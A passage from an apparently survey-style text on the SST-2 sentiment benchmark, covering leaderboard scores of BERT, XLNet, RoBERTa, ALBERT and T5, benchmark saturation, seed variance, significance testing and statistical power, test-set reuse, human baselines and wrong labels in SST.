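| XLNet, first version | June 2019 | 95.6 | 96.8 | Ensemble |
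| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 96.4 | 96.7 | Ensemble of 5 to 7 |
| ALBERT | September 2019 | 96.9 | 97.1 | Ensemble of 6 to 17 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | October 2019 | – | 97.5 | Single model |
| XLNet, later version | Late 2019 | 97.0 | 97.1 | Ensemble |
| DeBERTa-large | 2020 | 96.8 | – | – |

From BERT-large to T5, the test score rose by 2.6 points and the number of errors fell by half, from about 93 to 46. This was real progress on the task, and it closed most of the remaining gap to the human score of 97.8 in Nangia and Bowman's study. Development scores then stopped rising. XLNet scored 97.0, ALBERT 96.9 and DeBERTa 96.8, a range of about two of the 872 development sentences.

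T5 shows the flattening within a single family of models. Its developers trained five sizes in the same way and scored them all on the test set:

| T5 parameters | SST-2 | CoLA | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 91.8 | 41.0 | 69.2 |
| 220 million | 95.2 | 51.1 | 78.8 |
| 770 million | 96.3 | 61.2 | 85.6 |
| 2.8 billion | 97.4 | 67.1 | 89.7 |
| 11 billion | 97.5 | 71.6 | 94.5 |

The last model, four times as large as the one before it, classified two more SST-2 sentences correctly and scored at least 4.5 points higher on the other two tasks.

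Development and test scores are not interchangeable. BERT-large scored 93.2 on the SST-2 development set and 94.9 on the test set, a gap as wide as its lead over the best earlier system. The choice of set can also reverse a ranking. In July 2019 RoBERTa was 0.8 points ahead of XLNet on the development set (about seven sentences) and 0.1 behind it on the test set (about two). *RoBERTa* reported the best score on all nine tasks in development, but on only four on the leaderboard.

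Development scores also tend to overstate a system's performance. RoBERTa's developers tried six combinations of settings for each task, stopped training when the development score was best, and reported the median development score of five runs. A median protects against one lucky run, but the settings and the stopping point were still tuned to those 872 sentences. ALBERT's developers also used the development set to decide when to stop training.

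Ensembles can also make a system look better. For each task, ALBERT's developers averaged the predictions of 6 to 17 trained versions, chosen by their development scores. Comparing the resulting 97.1 on SST-2 with BERT-large's 94.9 therefore compares a group of models with a single model. T5's developers noted that running ALBERT's ensemble probably took more computation than running T5, although T5 has far more parameters.

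The choice of systems to compare also affects which one holds the record. Devlin and colleagues left out entries that used BERT as a component. XLNet's developers left ALBERT out of their later comparison because it needs much more computation, which they thought would make the result hard to interpret. *DeBERTa* leaves out T5, which is larger and has only test scores. There is a good reason for each omission, but "the best score" in these tables means the best among the systems that the researchers considered comparable.

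### Where the gains came from

A record SST-2 score shows that a whole system did better, without establishing that the new idea in the paper's title was the reason. Several of these papers contain the evidence to check whether it was.

On SST-2's development set, XLNet's later version scored 97.0 and BERT scored 93.2. But XLNet had also learned from far more text, about 33 billion word pieces against fewer than 4 billion for BERT, which used only books and Wikipedia articles. Its developers therefore trained another copy on books and Wikipedia alone, with BERT's settings, and compared it with the best of three versions of BERT-large. XLNet scored 94.4 and BERT 94.0, a difference of about three sentences. XLNet's method did help, but the benefit barely showed on SST-2 and was much clearer on RTE, where XLNet scored 81.2 and BERT 74.0.

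RoBERTa's developers took the opposite approach and changed almost nothing about BERT's design:

| Training of the model | SST-2 development score |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, original | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, similar amount of text | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, ten times as much text | 95.6 |
| The same, three times as many steps | 96.1 |
| The same, five times as many steps | 96.4 |

The largest gain came from better training on a similar amount of text, with bigger batches, a new choice of masked words each time the model saw a passage, and no next-sentence prediction. *RoBERTa* concludes that these results raise questions about how much model architecture and the pretraining objective matter compared with "more mundane details like dataset size and training time".

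If training time matters this much, a new model needs to be compared with a well-trained BERT. BERT-large's baseline score varies widely. *RoBERTa* lists it as 93.2 in one table and 93.7 in another. ALBERT's developers trained their own copy, which scored 93.0 after a short run and 94.6 after about three times as many steps. That difference of 1.6 points is nearly as large as BERT-large's original gain on SST-2. An ALBERT model with about the same training time as the longer-trained copy scored 95.4, a lead of 0.8 points. ALBERT looked much stronger against the short run, with a lead of 2.2 points.

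SST-2 scores can also move in the opposite direction from scores on other tasks. ALBERT's developers replaced BERT's next-passage exercise with a harder one, in which the model decides whether two passages are in the right order. Their average over five benchmarks rose from 79.2 to 80.1, but SST-2 fell from 91.1 to 90.3, so a team using SST-2 alone would have rejected the change.

### When the benchmarks filled up

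GLUE reached saturation in little over a year, meaning that scores were too close to the ceiling to show much further progress. According to Nangia and Bowman, the best average was 70.0 when GLUE appeared and 83.9 on May 24, 2019. They warned that little room remained below the human average of 87.1, and by July 25 three entries on the leaderboard had passed it. T5 reached 90.3 in October. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human baseline had since dropped to 23rd place.

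At the end of 2020, a DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, a tenth of a point above the human score of 89.8. An ensemble reached 90.3 a few days later. *DeBERTa* called passing the human score "an important milestone toward general AI", but added that the model was far from human-level understanding because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration.

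GLUE was not unusual. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. Of these, 654 had enough results to plot the best score over time, which gave 1,079 curves. A program sorted the curves by shape into three groups. In 460 the best score kept rising, in 241 it stood still and then jumped, and in the remaining 378 (35%) it came close to its final level early and then hardly moved.

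Ott and colleagues describe two dangers of continuing to use a saturated benchmark. Real differences between systems become harder to establish, and the remaining gains come increasingly from fitting the peculiarities of the test. The results from BERT to T5 are a clear case of the first. Whether the second applies to SST-2 depends on how the same systems perform on rewritten sentences and other text.

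Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded benchmark results. From a sample of the literature, they estimated that the website held about a third of the results that had set a record. The missing results could make a rising curve look flat, so the 35% is a rough figure.

### The concentration of research on a few datasets

Research concentrates on a few datasets. Ott and colleagues found that, among language datasets whose first recorded results date from 2018, the year GLUE appeared, the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as the other 78% combined. For language datasets of all years, the top 10% were used in as many papers as the rest. Half of the 1,318 language benchmarks in the collection they studied had results from fewer than three points in time.

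Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on a given task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and that the popular datasets came from a small number of elite institutions. In their summary of this work, Ott and colleagues note that researchers in language processing were an exception, creating and using new, task-specific datasets more than average. The general trend towards concentration is therefore weak evidence about GLUE, although the skewed popularity figures do cover language datasets.

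To find out what makes a dataset popular, Ott and colleagues compared 20 widely used datasets with 20 little-used ones. Seven of the popular datasets (35%) had their own leaderboard, and none of the little-used ones did. Popular datasets also tended to contain more separate tests and to come from well-known universities or companies. GLUE has all of these features. With only 40 datasets, the comparison cannot show which feature matters or whether having a leaderboard makes a dataset more popular.

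### The argument over best scores

Critics of leaderboards object mostly to their effect on what researchers do and publish. Ott and colleagues write that progress on best scores still heavily influences whether papers are accepted. If reviewers expect a record, researchers have reason to choose a benchmark and competing models that make one possible, and useful results below the record are harder to publish. For example, a version of ALBERT with 18 million parameters scored 91.7 on SST-2, while BERT-large, with 334 million, scored 93.0. For anyone who has to run a model on a phone, misclassifying 11 more sentences out of 872 may be a good trade for a model 18 times smaller.

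Declerck and colleagues add that teams in a fast-moving competition focus on the score and spend less time studying their systems' errors. Studying them would be easy for SST-2, since a system with 97% accuracy makes only about 26 mistakes on the development set, few enough to read in an afternoon.

It is less clear how common the pursuit of records is. Ott and colleagues say that records influence whether papers are accepted, but they do not measure the effect. They examined 365 papers that cite one of 20 benchmark datasets, and only 14 (3.8%) reported a new best score. So most published papers that mention a benchmark do not claim a record on it. The main complaint is that reviewers reject papers for lacking a record, and the sample cannot show how often that happens.

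One argument for leaderboards is that a public ranking with hidden labels gives every team the same test and stops teams from marking their own work. Koch and colleagues describe benchmarks as a way to coordinate scientists around shared problems, and progress on benchmarks as a form of social capital that motivates researchers and helps others judge them. Declerck and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that competition drives development with little human effort.

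XLNet appeared in June 2019 with a large lead over BERT. Within weeks, RoBERTa's developers showed on the same tasks that BERT's design could match XLNet with better training. XLNet's developers then retrained their model with RoBERTa's settings and published the comparison. The shared benchmark made it possible to quickly correct the misleading impression left by XLNet's lead. But the correction depended on controlled comparisons in the papers, because the July leaderboard showed only that RoBERTa and XLNet were a tenth of a point apart.

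Several proposed remedies would keep the shared tests. Ott and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers cover several kinds of task, set up a leaderboard, and report a collection of metrics instead of one overall number. GLUE already did the first two. Its website also shows the score for each task, but it ranks systems by the average.

### Where SST-2 is still in use

SST-2 has largely disappeared from the headline results of general-purpose models. SuperGLUE, which replaced GLUE as the main benchmark, has no sentiment task, so the SuperGLUE results for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, include no sentiment score. Reports on current leading models focus on harder tests, such as reasoning and programming.

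Researchers still use SST-2 to check a method quickly when they are not trying to set a record score. *ZeroTuning*, a 2025 study of how to improve language models without further training, used it this way. Others use it as training data. For example, a 2026 study applied a model fine-tuned on SST to psychotherapy sessions.

Researchers often use SST-2 to test models designed to need less computation. In *BERT-LSH*, Li and Yip (2024) tried to reduce the computation in BERT's attention mechanism, the step in which a model works out how strongly each word bears on every other word. Their version first groups words that are likely to be related, then compares only words in the same group. They trained two BERT models with two layers and about 4.7 million parameters, one with this shortcut and one without, on a single desktop graphics card. Few benchmarks are as convenient as SST-2 for an experiment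 this small. For example, fine-tuning the ordinary version on it took about two minutes.

Li and Yip did not have access to GLUE's test labels, so they used the development set as their test set. As a result, readers cannot compare their result directly with the leaderboard. The harm is otherwise small, because they trained both models for a fixed three passes through the data instead of using the development scores to choose when to stop.

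The ordinary model had an accuracy of 0.7672 and the model with the shortcut 0.7603, which is 669 and 663 correct answers on 872 sentences. Li and Yip describe the second score as "7% lower", but the difference is 0.7 percentage points. The model with the shortcut had a better loss, 0.4948 against 0.5009. Loss penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability. The abstract says that the model with the shortcut outperformed the ordinary one in fine-tuning, which is true for loss but not for accuracy.

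Both accuracies are also below the 80.1% that Socher and colleagues reported on the test set in 2013 for a model that only averages word representations. The low scores are unsurprising, since the models were very small and were trained on little text. The experiment shows how the shortcut affects a weak classifier, but a stronger model might lose more or less accuracy from it.

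## Repeated training runs and statistical tests of small gains

Many published gains on SST-2 amount to a handful more sentences classified correctly, and chance can produce a gain of that size. Fine-tuning involves random choices, so the same model gets a slightly different score each time a researcher trains it. Every score also depends on which sentences are in the test set.

### One model, 2,100 training runs

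Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only two random seeds. One seed determined the starting values of the final classification layer, which has 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, and the other determined the order of the training examples. They combined 15 seeds of each kind for SST-2, which makes 225 runs, and 25 of each kind for each of the three smaller tasks, which makes 625 runs per task.

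The scores below come from development data. The standard deviation measures how far a typical run falls from the average run.

| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation across runs | Best run | Earlier published scores, same model | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.1 | 91.4 | 88.0 and 90.7 | 89.2 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.9 | 77.3 | 70.0 and 70.4 | 83.8 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 10.1 | 67.6 | 60.6 and 62.1 | 63.6 |
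| SST-2 | 67,000 | 0.28 | 95.1 | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.6 |

On MRPC, the paraphrase task, the best BERT run beat the published scores of the newer models XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Scores on the three small tasks vary widely, partly because some runs failed and scored about as well as always giving the more common answer. SST-2 has at least seven times as many training examples, and its standard deviation of 0.28 points corresponds to two or three of the 872 development sentences.

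The starting values and the example order contributed about equally to the spread. Dodge and colleagues also conclude that some seeds are better than others. For SST-2, they compared the best and worst of the 15 sets of starting values and got a p-value of 0.033, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur 3.3% of the time if the starting values made no difference. But 15 seeds make 105 pairs, and the most extreme pair will usually look this different by chance. The p-value for the best and worst example orders was 0.000013, which is too small to be explained by the choice of the most extreme pair.

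### The best of several runs

The more runs a team tries, the higher its best development score will be, although the model and the method stay the same. Dodge and colleagues plot the expected best score against the number of runs, which lets a reader compare two models at equal effort. SST-2 scores were close to a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so the expected best is easy to calculate:

expected best of n runs = average run + c × standard deviation

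Here c is the expected largest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw, 1.16 for five and 2.78 for 225.

| Runs | Expected best, above the average run | In development sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 × 0.28 = 0.33 points | 3 |
| 225 | 2.78 × 0.28 = 0.78 points | 7 |

A team that reports the best of its five runs therefore has an advantage of a third of a point over a team that trained once. Devlin and colleagues also restarted BERT-large several times but did not report the scores of the other runs.

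Lucky seeds do not fully explain the 95.1. If the best of 225 runs was 0.78 points above the average, the average run scored about 94.3. The published 93.2 would then be almost four standard deviations below average, so the earlier experiments probably differed in more than their seeds. Frequent checking may explain part of the gap. Dodge and colleagues scored each SST-2 run on the development set every 100 training steps, about 126 times in all, and the best of 126 scores is usually higher than the last. Differences in software and training settings may explain the rest. Dodge and colleagues' comparison with earlier papers is good evidence that one model can have very different published scores, but weaker evidence that seeds are the cause on SST-2.

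Picking the best development score does not guarantee a good test score. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, studied this before BERT with two systems that find names in text. The developers of one had reported an F1 of 91.21, against 90.94 for the other, and called the improvement significant. Reimers and Gurevych trained the two systems again, 86 and 41 times, and changed only the seed:

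| System | Published F1 | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The system with the lower published score was better overall, and none of the other system's 86 runs reached its published score of 91.21. Development scores were poor predictors of test scores. For the Lample system, the run with the best development score got 90.31 on the test set, while the run with the second-best got 91.00. Reimers and Gurevych recommend that researchers publish the distribution of scores over many runs. Their systems did not use BERT-style pretraining, so the effect may differ in size on SST-2.

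### Sampling error and McNemar's test

SST-2's test sentences are a sample of the sentences that film critics write, and a different sample would give a different score. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between samples:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of sentences)

At 95% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,821), or 0.5 points, on the test set and 0.7 points on the 872 development sentences. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy. A test score of 95% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from 94% to 96%, and a development score of 95% with one from about 93.5% to 96.5%.

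These margins apply to one system's score. When two systems answer the same sentences, a set with many hard sentences lowers both scores, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score alone. McNemar's test makes use of this by ignoring every sentence on which both systems are right or both are wrong. If the systems are equally good, each remaining sentence is like a coin toss, and about half should favour each system. With b sentences that only the first system gets right and c that only the second gets right:

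McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose two systems disagree on 40 SST-2 test sentences, with the new system right on 25 and the old system right on 15. The new system leads by 10 sentences, or 0.55 points. McNemar's test statistic is 10² / 40 = 2.5. The difference would be significant if the statistic exceeded 3.84, which happens only 5% of the time when two systems are equally good, so the test cannot rule out chance here. A split of 26 to 14 would also fall short, but 27 to 13 would be significant.

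Papers rarely report how many sentences two systems disagree on, but their error counts set an upper limit. BERT-large made about 93 errors on the SST-2 test set, and the best earlier system made about 124. If they had no errors in common, they would disagree on 217 sentences, and McNemar's statistic would be 31² / 217 = 4.4, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Any overlap in errors would raise the statistic, so BERT-large's gain is significant in every case. BERT-base was ahead of the earlier system by only five sentences, which would be significant only if the two disagreed on six sentences or fewer, and separately built systems this accurate disagree on dozens.

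The improvement from BERT-large to T5 also passes the test easily, with 47 fewer errors and a statistic of at least 15.9. T5 made seven fewer errors than ALBERT, a difference that would pass only if the two models disagreed on no more than 12 sentences. On SST-2, the statistics support the overall progress of 2018 and 2019 much better than they support the ranking of individual systems.

### Too few sentences to detect a gain

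A significance test may miss a real improvement because the test set is too small. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimate power by simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They assume a true gain and a rate at which the two models agree, generate thousands of simulated test sets from these assumptions, run McNemar's test on each, and count how often it detects the gain.

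In their example, a new model is truly 2 points better than an old one, and the models agree on 90% of examples. The new model alone is then right on 6% of examples and the old model alone on 4%. The power, or the chance that a test detects the gain, is about 25% with 500 test examples and nearly 80% with 2,000. With 500 examples, the gain is significant only when the sample happens to exaggerate it, so significant results would overstate it by a factor of 1.9 on average.

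To see how this affects GLUE, Card and colleagues collected 14 papers on systems that matched or beat BERT on the leaderboard, with 119 comparisons of accuracy and 57 claims of improvement over the state of the art. They also obtained the test answers of ten strong models and used them to predict how often two models agree. From these data they estimated each task's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gain over the best system of May 2020 that the task's test set can detect with 80% power. They also predicted the next gain from the trend in earlier ones.

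| Task | Test size | Best accuracy | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 91.6 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

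A model with 97.2% accuracy on SST-2 makes about 51 errors. To reach the minimum detectable effect, a new model must make 19 fewer errors, a reduction of more than a third. It would then score 98.2%, above the 97.8% that people scored in Nangia and Bowman's study.

The average claimed gain, 0.57 percentage points, is about ten test sentences. At the agreement rate that Card and colleagues predict, two models with that gap would disagree on about 42 test sentences, and McNemar's test would detect a true gain of that size only about one time in three. It would detect the predicted next gain, about three sentences, less than one time in ten.

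Card and colleagues estimate that, across all the tasks, 46% of the 57 claims had adequate power and 51% would have been significant. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. The percentages are rough because the researchers lacked some systems' outputs and had to predict agreement rates and gains, and because the SST-2 average comes from only seven papers. The test set cannot confirm a claim with low power, though the claim may still be true.

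Card and colleagues suggest enlarging the SST-2 test set or no longer using it to compare models. Enlarging it would be a big job because, on the same assumptions, detecting a gain of 0.57 points with 80% power takes about 5,500 test sentences, and detecting a gain of 0.18 points takes about 50,000. SST-2 has 9,613 whole sentences across its training, development and test sets.

### Trained models and training methods

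McNemar's test compares two trained models, but most papers claim that a method of building models is better. BERT, for example, is both a method and a specific set of pretrained parameters that Google released, and most research has used those parameters. The 2,100 runs by Dodge and colleagues all started from one such set, so they cannot show how much results depend on chance in pretraining.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the copies. It beat all 25 on QQP, the task on duplicate questions, and did worse than the copies on a question-answering benchmark outside GLUE. These gaps may be due to luck or small differences in training. For instance, Sellam and colleagues had to pretrain for two million steps, twice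 the published number, to match the original's GLUE scores.

They also measured how often two copies give the same answer. On the 872 sentences of SST-2's development set, copies from the same pretraining run agreed 97.1% of the time and copies from different runs 95.6%, which means they disagreed on about 25 and 38 sentences. At the higher disagreement rate, two copies would disagree on about 80 test sentences. If those disagreements fall at random, one copy will often be ahead by nine sentences, or half a percentage point, although both were trained with the same procedure. Copies with similar scores can differ much more on text unlike the training data.

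Sellam and colleagues test claims about a method with a procedure they call the Multi-Bootstrap. It randomly resamples both the existing pretraining runs and the test examples, with repeats allowed, and calculates the new method's average gain on the resulting sample. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share in which the new method did worse.

Doubling the length of pretraining raised accuracy by 0.7 points on MNLI, the three-way entailment task (p < 0.001), and by 1.1 points on RTE (p = 0.14). The larger gain is less certain, probably because RTE's development set has only 277 examples. In another experiment, on gender bias, resampling only the training runs gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the examples gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.13. A test that ignores either source of random variation can therefore make a result look too certain.

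Scores also depend partly on luck in how the data is divided into training and test sets. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) examined programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers had compared such programs for years on one fixed division of *Wall Street Journal* text. Gorman and Bedrick got six of them to run and reproduced the published ranking on the usual test set of about 130,000 words, and every difference was significant by McNemar's test. They then divided the text at random 20 times and trained and tested the programs again.

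Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford program's lead over another program, LAPOS, was significant in only one of the 20 divisions. With corrected labels, the lead was significant in none, and Stanford scored lower than LAPOS in 14. Stanford's published lead was about a tenth of a point. SST-2 has also had one fixed division since 2013, and its test set has far fewer than 130,000 items.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) reply in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random divisions also give overly optimistic scores. They suggest harder divisions, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, and ideally several independent test sets. Their objection is about how well a system will do on new text. Gorman and Bedrick's method is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a ranking depends on one division of the data.

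### Reusing the same test set

A team can use the score from GLUE's website to guide its next submission, so over time systems may come to fit the particular test sentences. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), reusing a held-out test set in this way, on the face of it, invalidates its statistical guarantees.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst uses held-out data to find variables that correlate with the label, builds a classifier from those variables, and scores it on the same held-out data. The score is too high because the same data was used to choose the variables.

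Evidence from real competitions is more reassuring. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, which divides each test set into public and private parts. Entrants see their public scores during the competition, but the private scores decide the winner and appear only at the end. If entrants had fitted their systems to the public examples, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

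In the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the two scores nearly matched in all but one, where the organisers had not divided the data at random. The gaps were somewhat larger among the top tenth of entries, but typically under 1 point. The exceptions had very little data. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another used brain recordings from seven people. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites these results and the rebuilt ImageNet as evidence that overfitting was not the main problem with shared benchmarks.

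This is only partly comforting for SST-2. A gap of under 1 point is small in most Kaggle competitions, but it could be larger than the average claimed gain on SST-2. The four competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined most closely also had public test sets of at least 3,171 examples, and SST-2's smaller test set is easier to overfit.

*The Ladder* (2015) offers a reason why reusing a test set often does little harm: researchers may use it only to check whether a new system is well above the previous best, which gives them little information about individual examples. This explanation fits SST-2 less well, because a new record may beat the last by a tenth of a point.

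Researchers consult the development set far more often than the test set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies cases where tuning on such data ends with settings that do worse on new data than settings chosen earlier in the run. About 60% of tuning runs showed no such loss. The problem was much smaller with cross-validation than with a single held-out set like the one in SST-2.

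The top score on a leaderboard can also overstate a system's accuracy when no team has adapted to the test set. Suppose 20 systems all have a true accuracy of 97.2%, and each pair disagrees on about 42 SST-2 test sentences. Their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 sentences, and the best score should be about 8.6 sentences above the average. That is roughly half a percentage point, close to the average gain that papers claimed.

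### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Bean and colleagues found in 2025 that few benchmark papers used statistical tests. They left out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, so their result may not apply to the reports of the large AI developers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, cites the result and adds that it does not mean that every reported difference is noise.

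NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a checklist on which researchers state whether their paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, which *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces, researchers should state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the division of the data. For SST-2, error bars based on the 0.28-point spread between seeds would be about half as wide as bars based on the 0.5-point sampling error of the test set.

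*An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) states that its results come from single runs on 480 test examples, without error bars. On a test that small, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

*BELLS-O* (2026) compares systems that screen the use of chatbots for harmful content. The researchers ran most systems five times on the content-moderation test, and the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was at most 0.74 points. They give 95% intervals for the leaderboard's detection rates and compare the leading systems using McNemar's test, corrected for multiple comparisons. They ran their other test, on attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, only once.

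The checklist's guidelines do not cover whether the test set is large enough to detect the gain a paper claims. Card and colleagues recommend checking this before running the comparison, when a researcher can still choose a larger test set.

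## Human baselines, wrong labels and leaked test data

A larger test set would narrow the margin of error on an SST-2 score but would not fix wrong labels. Even a careful human judge loses points when a label is wrong or readers disagree about a sentence. A system can also gain points without judging sentiment well if its training text contained the test sentences and their labels.

### How people score on GLUE

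Nangia and Bowman hired workers on an online marketplace and gave them very little training. For each GLUE task, a worker read short instructions and labelled 20 development examples, and could click a button to see the correct answers. Workers needed to get only 65% right to continue, and they could change their answers after looking. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test examples per task (145 for WNLI), for an average of $17 an hour. The majority answer counted as the human answer.

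On SST-2, the majority answer of the five workers was right for 489 of 500 sentences (97.8%). The table compares people with BERT-large on all nine tasks, using the first metric where a task has two. The last two columns cover only the examples on which all five workers agreed.

| Task | Training examples | People | BERT-large | People, all five agree | BERT-large, same examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
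| CoLA | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 83.6 | 69.2 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.6 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| MNLI (matched) | 393,000 | 92.0 | 86.7 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 97.4 | 73.0 |
| WNLI | 600 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 |

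Whenever all five workers agreed about an SST-2 sentence in the sample, they also agreed with its label, which suggests that blatant mistakes are rare in the test labels. BERT got 2.5% of these sentences wrong. Disputed labels cannot explain those errors, so the errors are better evidence than the overall gap of 2.9 points that BERT was behind people on sentiment.

People averaged 87.1 on GLUE and BERT averaged 80.5. All but about half a point of that gap came from RTE and WNLI, the two tasks with the fewest training examples. On the other seven tasks, people's wins and losses against BERT almost cancelled out.

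People scored lower than BERT on QNLI and both paraphrase tasks, with the widest gap on QQP. How similar two Quora questions must be to count as the same is partly a convention, which BERT could learn from 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman did not have the material behind the QQP labels and found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels.

Two other results from Nangia and Bowman support this explanation. Where all five workers agreed, people trailed BERT by 3.1 points on QQP, down from 8.9, and overtook it on MRPC and QNLI. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 examples per task, it fell below people on both paraphrase tasks, to 78.5 on MRPC and 77.8 on QQP. Its score fell less on SST-2, to 90.4, apparently because judging sentiment depends less on knowing a dataset's conventions.

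Nangia and Bowman call their human baseline conservative because better-prepared people would score higher. On CoLA, linguistics doctoral students reached 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers.

### Claims of superhuman performance

By 2023 the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard and eighth on SuperGLUE's. Tedeschi and colleagues argue in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that such rankings do not show that systems understand language better than people do. Most of their detailed examples come from SuperGLUE, but their objections can be checked against SST-2.

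They first object that people and systems answer different sets of questions. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people labelled 100 test examples and systems labelled all of them. For the task of answering yes/no questions about a passage, the human sample was 3% of the test set. The SST-2 sample was 500 sentences, or 27% of the test set. A random sample favours neither side, but it makes the human score less certain. The standard error for the SST-2 sample is about 0.7 points, so the gap between people and T5, which scored 97.5, is well within the margin of error.

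Human scores are also calculated differently across tasks. Most use a majority vote, but SuperGLUE's word-sense task averages the scores of individual workers. A vote corrects many individual mistakes, so it usually gives a higher score than an average would. The SST-2 figure of 97.8 comes from a vote of five workers, which makes it similar to an ensemble score, and a typical single worker probably did worse.

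Hourly pay ranged from $3.60 on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and was not reported for some datasets. On one task with undisclosed pay, people got 18.2% of the answers wrong, although each answer was either right or wrong. Undisclosed pay is less of a concern for GLUE, because Nangia and Bowman reported their rates.

Faulty reference labels put people at a disadvantage against trained systems. In one SuperGLUE example, a passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with it, and the reference answer is "true". A trained system may match such a label by picking up a pattern in the training data, but a person who answers from the passage will be marked wrong.

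Comparing models with people can still show large gaps. In 2019 people led BERT by 30.8 points on WNLI and 23.5 on RTE. Low pay, brief training and faulty labels all tend to lower human scores, so they cannot explain these leads. On SST-2 the human baseline is useful as a rough ceiling. A system that scored clearly above 97.8 would match each sentence's three original raters more often than a vote of five other readers does, but it would not necessarily be better at judging sentiment.

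### Wrong labels in SST

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Jeremy Barnes, Lilja Øvrelid and Erik Velldal looked for sentences that all their classifiers misclassified. They trained four models on each of six datasets, which covered news, hotel reviews, tweets, film reviews (SST with five classes), product reviews and short social-media posts. The models were a simple word-counting model, a neural network that processes each sentence in both directions, one model built on ELMo and one built on BERT. The BERT model was the best on every dataset, but its score of 53.0% on SST was only 2.1 points above the word-counting model's, compared with a lead of 14.2 points on product reviews.

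All four models failed on 1,113 test sentences. Barnes and colleagues read these sentences, judged their sentiment for themselves and found that 277 of them, a quarter, had the wrong label. SST contributed 452 sentences before they removed the mislabelled ones and 361 afterwards:

wrong labels in SST = 452 − 361 = 91

91 / 2,210 test sentences = 4.1%

This is a minimum, because Barnes and colleagues did not check sentences that at least one model classified "correctly", and a model can agree with a wrong label. But it relies on one research team's judgement over the combined ratings of three workers, and the right label for some of these sentences may be a matter of opinion.

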